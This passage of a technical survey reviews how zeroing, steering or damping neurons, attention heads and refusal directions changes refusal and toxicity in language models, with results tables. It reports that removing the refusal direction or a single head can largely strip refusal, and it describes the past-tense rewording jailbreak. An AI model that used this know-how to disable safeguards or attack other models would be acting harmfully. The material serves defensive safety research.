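For the refusal test, Eswar and colleagues used the contrastive score from the previous section, which favours rows that push towards compliance on harmful prompts but not on harmless ones. They made separate edits for five categories of harm (hate, crime, adult, medical and legal), computed each score from 64 matched pairs, and tested each edited model on 500 harmful prompts and 500 matched harmless ones. They tested relevance propagation, integrated gradients and random selection on four models, and the consensus and average activation on Llama-3.1-8B only, for a total of 70 edited models.

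Most of the zeroed rows correspond to feed-forward neurons. On Llama-3.1-8B, 78% of the top 1% of rows ranked by relevance propagation were in the two matrices that feed these neurons, and zeroing a neuron's row in either matrix silences that neuron. About 15% were attention rows.

On this model, the three attribution-based selectors raised refusal of hate and crime prompts to between 0.82 and 0.95. The edited models refused at most 0.08 of the matched harmless prompts. The unedited model already refused 0.49 of the hate prompts, so the hate edit strengthened an existing behaviour. A stronger penalty for rows that matter to ordinary text improved both perplexity and refusal. With 2% of rows zeroed for hate, raising the penalty's weight λ from 0.3 to 0.5 lowered perplexity from 21 to 13 and raised refusal from 0.70 to 0.81.

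Zeroing the rows with the highest average activation lowered refusal of hate prompts from 0.49 to 0.12, the opposite of the intended effect. Eswar and colleagues found that hardly any of these rows had a strong contrastive score. Many were simply very active, and some of those supported refusal, so zeroing them weakened it.

An attribution method might succeed just by finding the right layers. To test this, the researchers built layer-matched controls, which zero the same number of rows in each layer as the real edit but choose the rows at random. They made three for each category:

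| Category | Rows zeroed | Refusal with the selected rows | Average refusal with random rows in the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2% | 0.814 | 0.274 |
| Crime | 2% | 0.926 | 0.264 |
| Adult | 1% | 0.498 | 0.043 |
| Medical | 10% | 0.768 | 0.003 |
| Legal | 10% | 0.560 | 0.005 |

The best single control reached only 0.386, on hate. Which rows the method picked within each layer clearly mattered.

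It is harder to say how much the choice of rows mattered. The hate controls refused less than the unedited model did (0.27 against 0.49), so part of the gap comes from random damage removing refusals. The selected rows also differ from random rows in two ways, since they favour compliance and, because of the penalty, tend to be unimportant for language. In the separate runs with random selection, zeroing 2% of rows raised perplexity to 32 and left the model unable to solve any GSM8K problem. The medical and legal controls zeroed 10%, so they may have produced little readable text, and gibberish doesn't count as refusal. Eswar and colleagues scored the controls only for refusal, so the 0.003 may reflect a broken model more than the choice of rows.

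A fairer control would also match the rows' importance for language. The edits based on average activation partly do this because they include the penalty, and they kept perplexity at 13 while refusal fell. The evidence for specificity is therefore good for hate and crime, where the controls refused a fair proportion of prompts, but it covers only relevance propagation on one model.

The classifier that counted refusals may also be unreliable. The score used to select the rows covers only how an answer begins, and the classifier is sensitive to the same stock openings, so a model that had learned only those openings could be counted as refusing. Eswar and colleagues point to SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests in 45 categories, where the hate and crime edits led to refusal rates of 0.76 to 0.98. These results show that the effect extends to new prompts, but the same classifier scored the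 responses, so they don't settle whether the refusals were genuine. The researchers say the definitive check would be a judge that recognises a wider variety of refusals.

### What the edits cost

The matched harmless prompts make these edits look much better than they are. On OR-Bench-Hard, the unedited Llama-3.1-8B refused 30% of prompts, while the models edited using attribution refused between 57% and 88%. The table shows a selection of edits. The unedited model scored 51% on GSM8K and 68% on MMLU.

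| Selector and category | Rows zeroed | Harmful refused | Matched harmless refused | OR-Bench-Hard refused | GSM8K change | MMLU change | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance propagation, hate | 2% | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.78 | −0.22 | −0.08 | 13 |
| Relevance propagation, crime | 2% | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.88 | −0.32 | −0.08 | 13 |
| Integrated gradients, crime | 0.5% | 0.84 | 0.08 | 0.66 | −0.34 | −0.09 | 13 |
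| Relevance propagation, medical | 10% | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.62 | −0.51 | −0.45 | 40 |
| Integrated gradients, medical | 1% | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.64 | −0.33 | −0.09 | 13 |
| Relevance propagation, legal | 10% | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.68 | −0.51 | −0.45 | 50 |
| Average activation, hate | 0.5% | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.19 | −0.38 | −0.06 | 13 |
| Random, hate | 1% | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.46 | −0.43 | −0.13 | 16 |

The contrast was even greater on Qwen3-8B, which refused 0.60 of OR-Bench-Hard before any edit. The crime and adult edits made with relevance propagation raised this to 1.00, although the edited models refused no more than 0.08 of the matched harmless prompts. Those prompts are an easy test, because the unedited models refused almost none of them and the researchers chose the edits partly for a low refusal rate on such prompts. An edit can pass this test and still make the model refuse nearly everything that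 looks at all suspicious.

The hate and crime edits on Llama-3.1-8B lowered GSM8K accuracy by 0.22 to 0.34 from a baseline of 0.51, so the model lost roughly two-fifths to two-thirds of its correct answers. Perplexity rose by only 2 to 4 points, which barely reflected this loss.

Much of the loss in arithmetic seems to come from zeroing rows at all, rather than from the extra refusals. Edits based on average activation made the model refuse less but still lowered its GSM8K score by 0.21 to 0.38, and random edits lowered it by 0.43 or more. A gentler change, such as scaling the same rows by one half, might do less harm, but the study did not test one.

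Most of the medical and legal edits severely damaged general capability. Under relevance propagation, GSM8K accuracy fell to zero, MMLU fell by about 45 percentage points, and perplexity rose to between 40 and 50. Eswar and colleagues attribute this to a weak signal. Only about 2% of rows had a strong contrastive score for these categories, compared with 6% for hate, so the method had to zero many more rows to raise refusal. The consensus and random selection did similar damage. Integrated gradients did less because it zeroed only 1% of rows, although it still lost a third of a point or more on GSM8K. The medical edit from relevance propagation also transferred poorly to SORRY-Bench, where the edited model refused 30% of the medical prompts, about the same as the overall rate before editing.

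No selection method was best in every comparison, so a good result on one model is weak evidence of how well a method will work on another. Integrated gradients produced more refusals than relevance propagation in nine of ten comparisons on two smaller Llama models, but on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B each method did better in some categories.

### Why two nearly separate lists both worked

Relevance propagation and integrated gradients share only 3–6% of their top rows, compared with about 0.5% expected by chance. Eswar and colleagues conclude that refusal is redundant, meaning that many different edits can produce it.

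The selected rows push towards compliance, and silencing either list succeeded. In the toy case with a backup unit, by contrast, silencing one unit alone fails.

Two lists of rows can be equally effective and almost entirely different. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 rows each add 0.01 to a score for answering, and the model refuses once that score falls by 1. Zeroing any 100 of them is then enough to make it refuse. If two selectors each picked 100 rows at random, they would share about 10, or about 5% of the 190 different rows on the two lists.

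Intervening on the two lists could also interrupt the same process at different stages. On Llama-3.1-8B, 44% of the top hate rows under relevance propagation were in the last third of the layers, while 40% of those under integrated gradients were in the first third. If the early rows pass information to the late ones, disabling either group has the same result. The published experiments don't separate these explanations. A researcher could start by zeroing the early rows and checking whether the late rows' outputs change. Under either explanation, neither list contains the complete mechanism.

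### Steering heads towards refusal

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues tested sufficiency at runtime on attention heads. Their method, Generative Causal Mediation, ranks heads by the whole-response score described earlier, using the same 50 pairs of prompts. They steered the top-ranked heads in three models and compared the results with those from steering heads chosen by probes or at random.

The experiments used three steering methods. The first adds the difference between a head's average outputs on harmful and harmless prompts. The second overwrites the head's output with its scaled average on harmful prompts. The third, ReFT, trains a small module on examples of the desired responses. A steered response counted as a success only if a judge model gave it the top score for relevance, for fluency and for being more hesitant than the original answer. The table shows the success rate on the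 refusal task, averaged over 120 combinations of steering strength and number of heads.

| Model and steering method | Activation patching | Attribution patching | Zero ablation | Probes | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B, add difference | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Qwen-14B, overwrite | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Qwen-14B, trained | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
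| OLMo-13B, add difference | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| OLMo-13B, overwrite | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| OLMo-13B, trained | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| SOLAR-10.7B, add difference | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| SOLAR-10.7B, overwrite | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| SOLAR-10.7B, trained | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Choosing heads by their causal effect usually helped, and the gradient-based estimate did almost as well as actual patching. The exception was OLMo, where probes sometimes did better and, with trained steering, even random heads slightly outperformed the causal choice. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues found more generally that careful selection matters less when the steering is also trained. Training may make up for a poor choice of heads.

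Selecting heads by zero ablation did poorly, and a likely reason is that the researchers silenced each head on the harmless prompt. A head that produces refusals may do little on that prompt, so silencing it has no visible effect, even though strengthening it would have one.

The averages are low partly because they include many settings that were too weak or too strong. The best setting with fewer than 10% of heads reached 1.00 on Qwen, 0.98 on OLMo and 0.64 on SOLAR, but these scores come from the same 50 prompts used to choose the heads. The paper also reports extremely small p-values for the overall advantage of patching. These overstate the certainty of the result, because the tests treat each combination of settings as a separate observation even though all of them reuse those prompts.

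Success in this task means the model is reluctant to help with a harmless request. In one example, the steered model refused to write a speech promoting peace because "it goes against my programming". Steering succeeded 40–80% of the time on ordinary instructions that the researchers had not used to select the heads, so these heads can control refusal. The experiment didn't test whether the same heads could make a model refuse only harmful requests.

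The evidence for specificity is also mixed. For some models and tasks, steering every head with an unscaled vector worked about as well as steering a selected few, though it sometimes made answers less fluent or relevant. MMLU scores fell as steering strength or the number of steered heads increased. Yet steering the heads chosen by the selectors that found the smallest effective sets tended to lower scores the most, while steering all heads gently was highly effective and lowered scores little. Changing fewer units does not guarantee fewer side effects, because each unit may need to be steered much more strongly.

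### Safety heads and self-repair

Silencing units tests whether refusal depends on them. Zhou and colleagues weakened refusal considerably by removing a single head. They also found that the important heads overlap between models trained from the same base, which suggests that some of the relevant structure exists before safety training. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that several chat models depended heavily on a limited subset of heads.

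How much refusal depends on a few heads varies with training. Huang and colleagues randomly switched off heads during training, which kept the model from relying on the same few. Silencing heads afterwards then weakened its safety behaviour less. A head that is nearly essential to refusal in one model may therefore be replaceable in another.

Silencing many heads also made one model respond increasingly often with "I'm sorry, but I'm not sure what you mean by", which a search for apologies would miscount as refusal. Huang and colleagues interpret these replies as confusion, not as a recovery of safety.

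Ablating one unit at a time can miss important units because networks partly compensate for damage, an effect called self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they ablated one attention layer, another changed its output and made up for part of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly silences units during training and would directly encourage backups.

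Researchers measure self-repair by comparing a head's direct contribution with the total effect of removing it. If a head adds 2 to the logit of the right token, but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.5, later parts of the model have made up the other 1.5. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports these measurements for every head in Pythia-1B, a small open model, on a million tokens of ordinary text. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, and the same pattern appeared in other models of various sizes. But the repair was usually incomplete and varied from token to token.

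The compensating unit is not always a spare. *Copy Suppression* (2023) studies a simple task in which three heads copy a name to the output. Some later heads normally push the copied name down. Without the copying heads there is less to push down, so these heads hold back less, and the name loses less support than expected. If later component c contributes xᶜ to the output before the ablation and yᶜ after it, its share of the repair is

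(yᶜ − xᶜ) / Σᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢ)

where the sum covers all later components. Two such suppressing heads accounted for 39% of the repair.

None of these three studies looked at refusal, but something similar happens there. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026) searched Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B for features whose joint removal stopped a refusal. These features are directions in the residual stream that a separate network learns to pick out. Many of those they found were inactive on the prompts where they seemed to matter. When the researchers ablated only the active features, many of the refusals came back. Their explanation is that removing the active features switches on others that take over.

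For neurons, the best evidence comes from models that accept both images and text. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated their search after silencing the neurons they had already found. The first round had found only 38–78% of the eventual total, depending on the model, so a single search can miss many of the units involved. When all of these neurons were silenced, refusals of directly harmful requests fell only slightly in some cases and almost disappeared in others.

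Li and colleagues found that in some models, ablation mainly removed stock refusal phrases, and a judge model still rated many of the responses as refusals. Units that seem necessary for refusing may therefore be necessary only for producing phrases such as "I cannot".

Self-repair limits what ablation can show about necessity, whether or not the ablation has an effect. A head may matter in the intact model even if ablating it changes nothing, because other components can compensate for its loss. If ablating a group has a large effect, the group was necessary under those conditions, but the result could differ with another kind of ablation or other prompts.

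Researchers can look for backups by removing the units already found and repeating the search. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) did this for the connections that models use to tell living things from objects. The second search found almost nothing in any of four models, so not every behaviour has a compact backup. The paper notes that the search could have missed a backup spread over many connections.

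### Many units, one direction

Ablating the refusal direction often removes refusal more completely than silencing individual units. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports that removing this direction in OLMo-3 reduced the refusal rate from 0.25 to zero and hardly changed performance on a moral judgment task. Refusal can depend on one direction even when individual units are redundant. If many heads and neurons write to the same direction, any of them can replace another, but removing the direction cancels all their contributions.

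*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) provides some direct evidence that heads contribute to a common direction. It finds a direction shared by refusals of harmful requests and refusals for lack of knowledge. In three models, ablating the five heads most aligned with this direction weakened the signal along it more than ablating random heads did. Patching the five aligned heads into other prompts strengthened the signal. The paper does not claim that the heads form a complete causal circuit.

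Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, measured sufficiency and necessity together. They worked with connections between a model's components, not with individual units. Let m be a measure of refusal, "clean" the normal run, "corrupt" a run without the refusal direction, and C a set of connections. They define

F = (m(only C clean) − m(corrupt)) / (m(clean) − m(corrupt))

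N = (m(clean) − m(only C corrupt)) / (m(clean) − m(corrupt))

F measures sufficiency as the share of refusal that remains when only the connections in C work normally. N measures necessity as the share that disappears when only those connections are disrupted. In the earlier toy example with two interchangeable units, either unit alone would have F = 1 and N = 0.

Qwen2.5-7B refused 93.8% of harmful prompts, and removing its refusal direction cut this to 6.3%. With only the 3,000 top-ranked connections working normally, the model refused 95.3%, so those connections were sufficient for refusal. With only those connections disrupted, it still refused 20.3%, so they were necessary for most refusals but not all. Disrupting matched random sets of connections barely affected an internal refusal score.

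The researchers then disrupted the selected connections again and restored only one number at each token of the prompt, the strength of the refusal direction at layer 15. This recovered 94% of the lost refusal score, so these connections seem to matter mainly because they build up that direction. The test is somewhat biased toward this result, because the researchers also defined the corrupted run by removing the same direction.

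Even a thorough test of this kind may not identify what the model normally uses. The same paper traced how steering affects refusal in later layers. A chosen set of 8,000 connections carried nearly all the effect of steering against refusal, and blocking them eliminated that effect entirely. But a steering vector is an artificial input, and the connections that transmit it may not be the ones that produce refusal without steering.

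In Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu's experiments on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, about 3,000 connections carried almost the whole effect of steering the model along a sycophancy direction. But that direction explained less than a third of the difference in the model's behaviour between instructions to be sycophantic and instructions not to be.

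## What does damping toxic-text neurons do to ordinary text?

Most of the studies discussed so far tried to change whether a model refuses. Others try to stop models from writing insults, slurs and threats by turning down the neurons that respond to such text. Many of these experiments use base models, which continue a text instead of answering requests and rarely refuse anything. It is therefore more important to check for lost knowledge and worse writing than for over-refusal.

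### Turning neurons down in proportion to a score

AurA is an early method that later studies still use for comparison. To build it, Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024), in *Whispering Experts*, treated every feed-forward neuron as a detector of toxic text. They ran 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic Wikipedia comments through a model and recorded each neuron's highest response to each comment. From these they computed the neuron's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment produces a higher response than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. A neuron that responds equally to both scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1. AurA multiplies the response of every neuron that scores above 0.5 by

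factor = 2(1 − AUROC)

and leaves the others alone.

Suppose a neuron's highest responses are 3.0 and 1.0 on two toxic comments, and 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 1.5 and 2.0 on five harmless ones. Of the ten possible pairs of a toxic and a harmless comment, the toxic one has the higher response in eight (all five pairs for 3.0 and three for 1.0). The AUROC is therefore 8/10 = 0.8, and the damping factor is 2(1 − 0.8) = 0.4. The factor applies to all text, so the toxic comment's response of 3.0 drops to 1.2 and the harmless comment's response of 2.0 drops to 0.8.

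Each neuron's damping factor is the same at every token, so an operator can store it in the weights. The edit damps every neuron that scores above chance, but most only slightly, and even the strongest detectors in the tested models keep a factor of about 0.2 to 0.3.

Suau and colleagues arrived at this rule after trying cruder ones on MPT-7B, an open model:

| Change | Neurons changed | Toxicity divided by | Rise in neutral-text perplexity |
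|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | all above 0.5 | not reported | over 1,000 in total |
| Zero | best number, found by search | 1.1 | 0.06 |
| Multiply by 0.5 | best number, found by search | 2.3 | 0.92 |
| AurA | all above 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.34 |

The weight edits by Eswar and colleagues, which greatly reduced arithmetic ability, also set rows to zero. The results for MPT-7B support the idea that a gentler change can reduce toxicity more and do less damage. Damping random sets of neurons raised perplexity and left toxicity almost unchanged, so the choice of neurons also mattered.

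### The cost on neutral text

The main toxicity test samples 25 continuations from a model for each prompt, which is the beginning of a sentence. The score is the share of prompts for which a classifier labels at least one continuation toxic. The table shows this score, the perplexity on Wikipedia sentences and on toxic comments, and the percentage of general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA that the model answers correctly. Each cell gives the value before and after AurA.

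| Model | Toxicity | Perplexity, Wikipedia | Perplexity, toxic comments | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 0.38 → 0.18 | 9.0 → 9.5 | 171 → 312 | 38.2 → 22.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.40 → 0.24 | 7.4 → 7.6 | 152 → 294 | 52.7 → 47.9 |
| MPT-7B | 0.33 → 0.19 | 6.0 → 6.3 | 197 → 398 | 27.5 → 18.1 |
| MPT-30B | 0.39 → 0.24 | 5.7 → 6.0 | 185 → 330 | 52.8 → 47.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.38 → 0.17 | 6.2 → 7.0 | 168 → 299 | 59.3 → 56.7 |
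| Llama-2-7B | 0.38 → 0.22 | 6.0 → 8.0 | 57 → 3,853 | 49.0 → 46.4 |

For the Falcon and MPT models, which have 7 to 40 billion parameters, damping raised perplexity by only 0.2 to 0.5 on neutral text but by 141 to 201 on toxic comments. It therefore mainly affected toxic text, as the researchers intended. Perplexity on neutral text rose more for Mistral and especially for Llama-2.

The design of those two models may be part of the reason. In both, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, and AurA scores and damps each number separately. If AurA applies a factor of 0.4 to both, an active neuron's output falls to about 16% of its original value or less. Suau and colleagues suggest studying how this design interacts with damping but did not test this explanation.

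AurA also works on newer models, though other methods now reduce toxicity further. *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (2024) reports that AurA cut toxicity by a factor of 2.0 on Gemma-2-2B and 3.1 on Llama-3-8B. A method that moves activations towards those typical of non-toxic text cut it by factors of up to 7.5 and 4.3 on the same two models, with little change in perplexity or MMLU.

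### What Wikipedia perplexity leaves untested

After damping, Falcon-7B's TriviaQA score fell by 15.5 points, a loss of two-fifths of its correct answers, while its perplexity on neutral Wikipedia text barely changed. Llama-2 had the largest rise in perplexity but one of the smallest losses on TriviaQA. Ranking the models by their rise in perplexity therefore did not show which ones lost the most on TriviaQA.

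Some of the loss comes from the scoring, which requires an exact match. When asked where a baseball team comes from, the unmodified model answered "Baltimore". The damped model gave the same answer in a full sentence, which counted as wrong. Suau and colleagues attribute at least half of the drop to wordier answers. But when they rescored Falcon-7B and accepted partial matches, the loss was still about 9 points, so wordiness accounts for closer to two-fifths. The average over five knowledge and common-sense tests fell by only 2.4 points, partly because the score on a truthfulness test rose by 5.4.

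Human annotators compared continuations with and without AurA for 100 prompts per model, half of them toxic. On average, they found the damped model's text less toxic in 35% of cases and more toxic in 14%, but less coherent in 32% and more coherent in 14%. For Llama-2, they found it less coherent in 50% of cases and more coherent in 7%. Of the continuations that became less coherent, 43% were exactly as toxic as the original, so removing toxic content doesn't fully explain the loss of coherence. The published figures combine toxic and harmless prompts, so they don't show how often damping makes ordinary text worse.

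The sharp rise in perplexity on toxic comments is hard to interpret. Suau and colleagues count it as a success, since a model that assigns such text a low probability is less likely to write it. But many harmless tasks involve reading abuse. A forum moderator may ask whether a comment breaks the rules, and a teacher may want a summary of a bully's messages. If a neuron responds to "kill" in threats, AurA also damps it in the question about killing a Python process. Wikipedia articles contain little text of this kind, and none of the five knowledge and common-sense tests focuses on it.

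### The same rule in models that take images

In *SGM*, Wang, MaungMaung and Echizen (2025) applied AurA's formula to models that answer questions about images. They computed each neuron's AUROC from 2,163 pairs of toxic and detoxified responses to images, then, at runtime, damped the neurons in the layers that process image and text together. The intervention adds about 5% to response time.

LLaVA-1.5-7B's share of harmful responses fell from 45.0% to 4.5%. The test prompts include instructions to describe a picture in abusive language, so this result is mainly about explicit toxicity.

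Damping slightly reduced overall performance on harmless inputs, but the effect varied by model and type of question. On MM-Vet, a set of open-ended questions about images, the total score fell from 25.1 to 23.4 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 26.1 to 24.2 for MiniGPT-4, but rose slightly for ShareGPT4V. Scores on questions that require reading text in an image fell more, by 16% to 20% in three of the four models. In the larger LLaVA, for example, they fell from 21.5 to 17.2. Human ratings of fluency on a ten-point scale changed by at most 0.3.

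SGM worked without increasing refusals. LLaVA-1.5-7B refused 0.2% of requests with it and 0.6% without it, compared with 40.7% under a rival defence that replaces suspicious images with written descriptions. Wang and colleagues point out that a low refusal rate does not measure false positives on harmless discussions of sensitive topics. One of their examples shows what such an error could look like. Given an image with a toxic slogan, the damped model wrote about peace and equality. That is a good result if the user wanted propaganda, but a moderator who needs to know what the slogan says would get a wrong answer that doesn't look like a refusal.

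The choice of calibration data also changed the side effects. Damping LLaVA with factors computed from text alone gave a harmful rate of 6%, the same as SGM on the same 313 examples. But the model kept only 78.7% of its MM-Vet score, compared with 92.9% under SGM, and 161 of its responses were shorter than 50 tokens, compared with 3 under SGM.

### Do these neurons cause toxic text?

AurA and SGM select neurons by AUROC, which measures association, so they do not use causal attribution. Like other methods that only compare activations, they do not account for what a neuron writes to the residual stream. A neuron could score highly because it helps the model recognise an insult and reply politely. Damping it would make the model worse at recognising insults without making it write fewer. The random controls for AurA show that the selected neurons matter as a group, but the group may include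 many neurons like this.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses, one preferred and one not. An earlier explanation was that DPO reduces toxicity by damping a few toxic neurons. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested how much of the reduction such neurons can explain. They trained a probe to find a direction for toxicity in the residual stream and picked the 256 neurons whose output vectors were most closely aligned with it. They then took the model from before DPO, set those neurons to their average activations after DPO, and changed nothing else.

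| Model | Toxicity score before DPO | After DPO | With only the 256 neurons changed | Share of DPO's reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 24% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% |

The rest of the reduction came from tiny shifts across the whole network. Slightly more than half of all neurons moved away from toxicity during DPO, and the others moved towards it. Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that moved away into four groups, by whether a neuron's output vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether its activation is positive or negative. When they set all four groups to their post-DPO values, toxicity fell about as much as it did under DPO, and more in two models.

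An intervention that only reproduces what DPO does to the obvious toxic neurons would therefore achieve little. Damping the same neurons more strongly might achieve more, because the experiment moved them only as far as DPO had, but it might also do more harm, because each neuron would have to change further. The results don't contradict AurA, which damps many more neurons and chooses them by what they respond to. However, methods that only damp, including AurA, can't strengthen neurons that have positive activations and write away from toxicity, even though these neurons help more when they are stronger.

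Making small changes to many neurons also has side effects on ordinary text, but they may not show up in every measure. Yang and colleagues adjusted 55% of Llama-3.1-8B's neurons by 1% each, up or down depending on the neuron's group, and matched DPO's toxicity score of 0.241. Perplexity on Wikipedia text hardly changed, but a score for word overlap between the model's continuations and the real text fell by 13%. DPO reduced word overlap by only 2% but roughly doubled perplexity, from about 7 to 15.

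### Choosing neurons by gradient instead

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CANS*, replace association with gradient attribution and include ordinary text in the calculation. For each feed-forward neuron j they compute two numbers. The first, g, is the neuron's activation multiplied by the gradient of the target, summed over all tokens and averaged over examples. For toxicity, the target rises as toxic words in the model's own responses become less likely. The second, F, measures how much scaling the neuron disturbs the model's predictions when it continues passages from WikiText. The neuron's factor is

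αⱼ = 1 + c · gⱼ / (Fⱼ + λ)

where λ is a small constant that prevents extreme values and c depends on how much total disturbance the researchers allow. With c = 0.1 and g = −2, a neuron whose Fⱼ + λ is 1 gets a factor of 0.8, while one that matters more to ordinary text, with a value of 4, gets 0.95. A positive g strengthens the neuron, which AurA's rule cannot do. For toxicity, the researchers limited the factors to between 0.25 and 1.75 and stored them in the weights.

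The baselines are AurA, ordinary fine-tuning, and a version of the method that selects neurons by gradient but scales them all equally, ignoring F. Capability is the average score on a reasoning test, an instruction-following test and MMLU. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Qwen3-4B, toxic rate | Qwen3-4B, capability | Llama-2-7B, toxic rate | Llama-2-7B, capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
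| None | 19.2 | 74.5 | 37.3 | 36.5 |
| AurA | 10.8 | 73.0 | 21.5 | 35.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 4.5 | 73.9 | 17.8 | 34.6 |
| Gradient, equal scaling | 4.3 | 72.8 | 17.0 | 36.2 |
| CANS | 1.0 | 75.0 | 16.5 | 37.9 |

Selecting neurons by gradient reduced toxicity more than AurA did, with a similar or smaller loss of capability. Accounting for ordinary text as well eliminated the measured loss. However, Wu and colleagues report each steering method at the setting with the lowest toxic rate, so the methods differ in how strongly they intervene as well as in which neurons they select. The capability tests also include no harmless requests that look toxic, such as a moderator's, so they would miss any damage to those requests.

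When the same researchers applied AurA's rule to harmful requests, the attack success rate on Llama-3-8B fell to zero, but the capability score fell from 68.9 to 12.3. This is possibly because many neurons separate harmful from harmless text almost perfectly in this setting, in which case the formula nearly silences all of them.

Work on social bias shows that suppressing neurons can damage a model while appearing to improve it. StereoSet measures how often a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to an anti-stereotyped one, and how often it prefers a meaningful sentence to a nonsensical one. The ideal for the first measure is 50%, which a model choosing at random would also score. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an older method that picks feed-forward neurons by integrated gradients and suppresses them. On gender stereotypes in Llama-3.2-3B, the method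 moved the preference for stereotyped sentences from 82% to 45%, close to the ideal, but it also reduced the preference for meaningful sentences from 98% to 66%.

Their own method also uses integrated gradients but acts later in the network, on the inputs to the final layer that produces token scores rather than on feed-forward neurons. It fixes the highest-scoring inputs at a constant value while the model runs. On the same test, it lowered the stereotype figure only to 67–70%, and the preference for meaningful sentences stayed at about 98%.

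Lin and colleagues also used a set of questions whose right answer is "unknown" unless the text settles the matter. On Llama-3.1-8B, the better of their two variants raised accuracy from 54.5% to 74.5% when the text left the answer open, but lowered it from 91.2% to 89.0% when the text gave the answer. On Llama-3.2-3B, the same variant lowered accuracy by 4.7 points on questions the text answered, about half as much as it raised accuracy on the others.

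## What does silencing or scaling attention heads do to harmless requests?

Park and colleagues selected just 11 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B for ASGuard, a method that repairs one specific weakness in a model's refusals. They report that it blocks the attack that exploits this weakness "while preserving general capabilities and minimizing over refusal". Their measurements support the claim about capabilities much better than the one about over-refusal.

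Many chat models refuse "How to make a Molotov cocktail?" but answer "How did people make a Molotov cocktail?", apparently because the past tense makes it look like a question about history. On Llama-3.1-8B, rewording requests in the past tense had an attack success rate of 42%.

### How ASGuard finds the heads

Park and colleagues started with 100 harmful requests and used another model to reword each one 20 times. A judge model rated every answer from 1 to 10 for harmfulness, and only a 10 counted as a successful attack. They then formed one group of requests that the model refused in the present tense but answered in the past tense, and another that it refused in both.

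For each group, the researchers used EAP-IG, the gradient method for scoring connections, to trace what changes inside the model between the two tenses. Each run paired a request with a reply. Where the attack had worked, the past-tense request was paired with the model's harmful answer and the present-tense request with a refusal. Where it had failed, both were paired with refusals. All the feed-forward blocks appeared in both sets of connections, so the comparison could not single any out. The researchers kept the few heads that appeared only where the attack had worked: 11 in Llama-3.1-8B, 7 in Qwen2.5-7B, 9 in Gemma-2-9B and 10 in OLMo-2-7B.

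This comparison filters out heads that process the past tense whether or not the attack works. But the successful runs also contain harmful answers, so some of the remaining heads may help write those answers and have little to do with tense. The comparison also includes no harmless requests, so it can't show whether any of these heads help answer ordinary questions.

Some of the heads seem to serve ordinary functions. A linear probe on one of them in layer 13 distinguished past from present tense for 77% of prompts. That head would presumably also respond to "How did people kill a Python process in the 1990s?" The evaluation has no test set for harmless questions about the past, although they are the requests most similar to the attack.

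### Ablation, scaling and fine-tuning

The simplest intervention was zero ablation of the selected heads at runtime. Learned scaling instead gives each channel of each head its own factor. A head in Llama-3.1-8B has 128 channels, so the 11 heads have 1,408 factors between them. With all the model's weights frozen, training adjusts the factors *s* to minimise

L(s) = −average of ln P(refusal | harmful request; s)

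over the attack prompts. This loss has no term for harmless requests. Factors that made the model refuse everything would satisfy it just as well as factors that fixed only the past-tense weakness.

The full method adds what Park and colleagues call preventative fine-tuning. They hold the scaling fixed while training the model's ordinary weights to refuse, then remove the scaling. This is meant to make training build refusals from other parts of the network while the vulnerable heads are suppressed. The finished model has no scaled heads but has small changes throughout its weights, so its results are not evidence about the effects of changing a few heads at runtime.

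In the table, each cell gives the percentage for the original model, then with ablation, with scaling alone and with the full method.

| Model | Past-tense attack success | OR-Bench-Hard refused | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42 → 29 → 13 → 8 | 28.9 → 34.7 → 66.2 → 66.8 | 68.2 → 65.2 → 64.3 → 68.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51 → 41 → 37 → 8 | 12.9 → 14.6 → 42.6 → 70.5 | 74.2 → 74.0 → 73.1 → 74.0 |
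| Gemma-2-9B | 38 → 34 → 26 → 19 | 70.5 → 73.6 → 72.4 → 88.0 | 72.2 → 71.5 → 50.3 → 72.2 |
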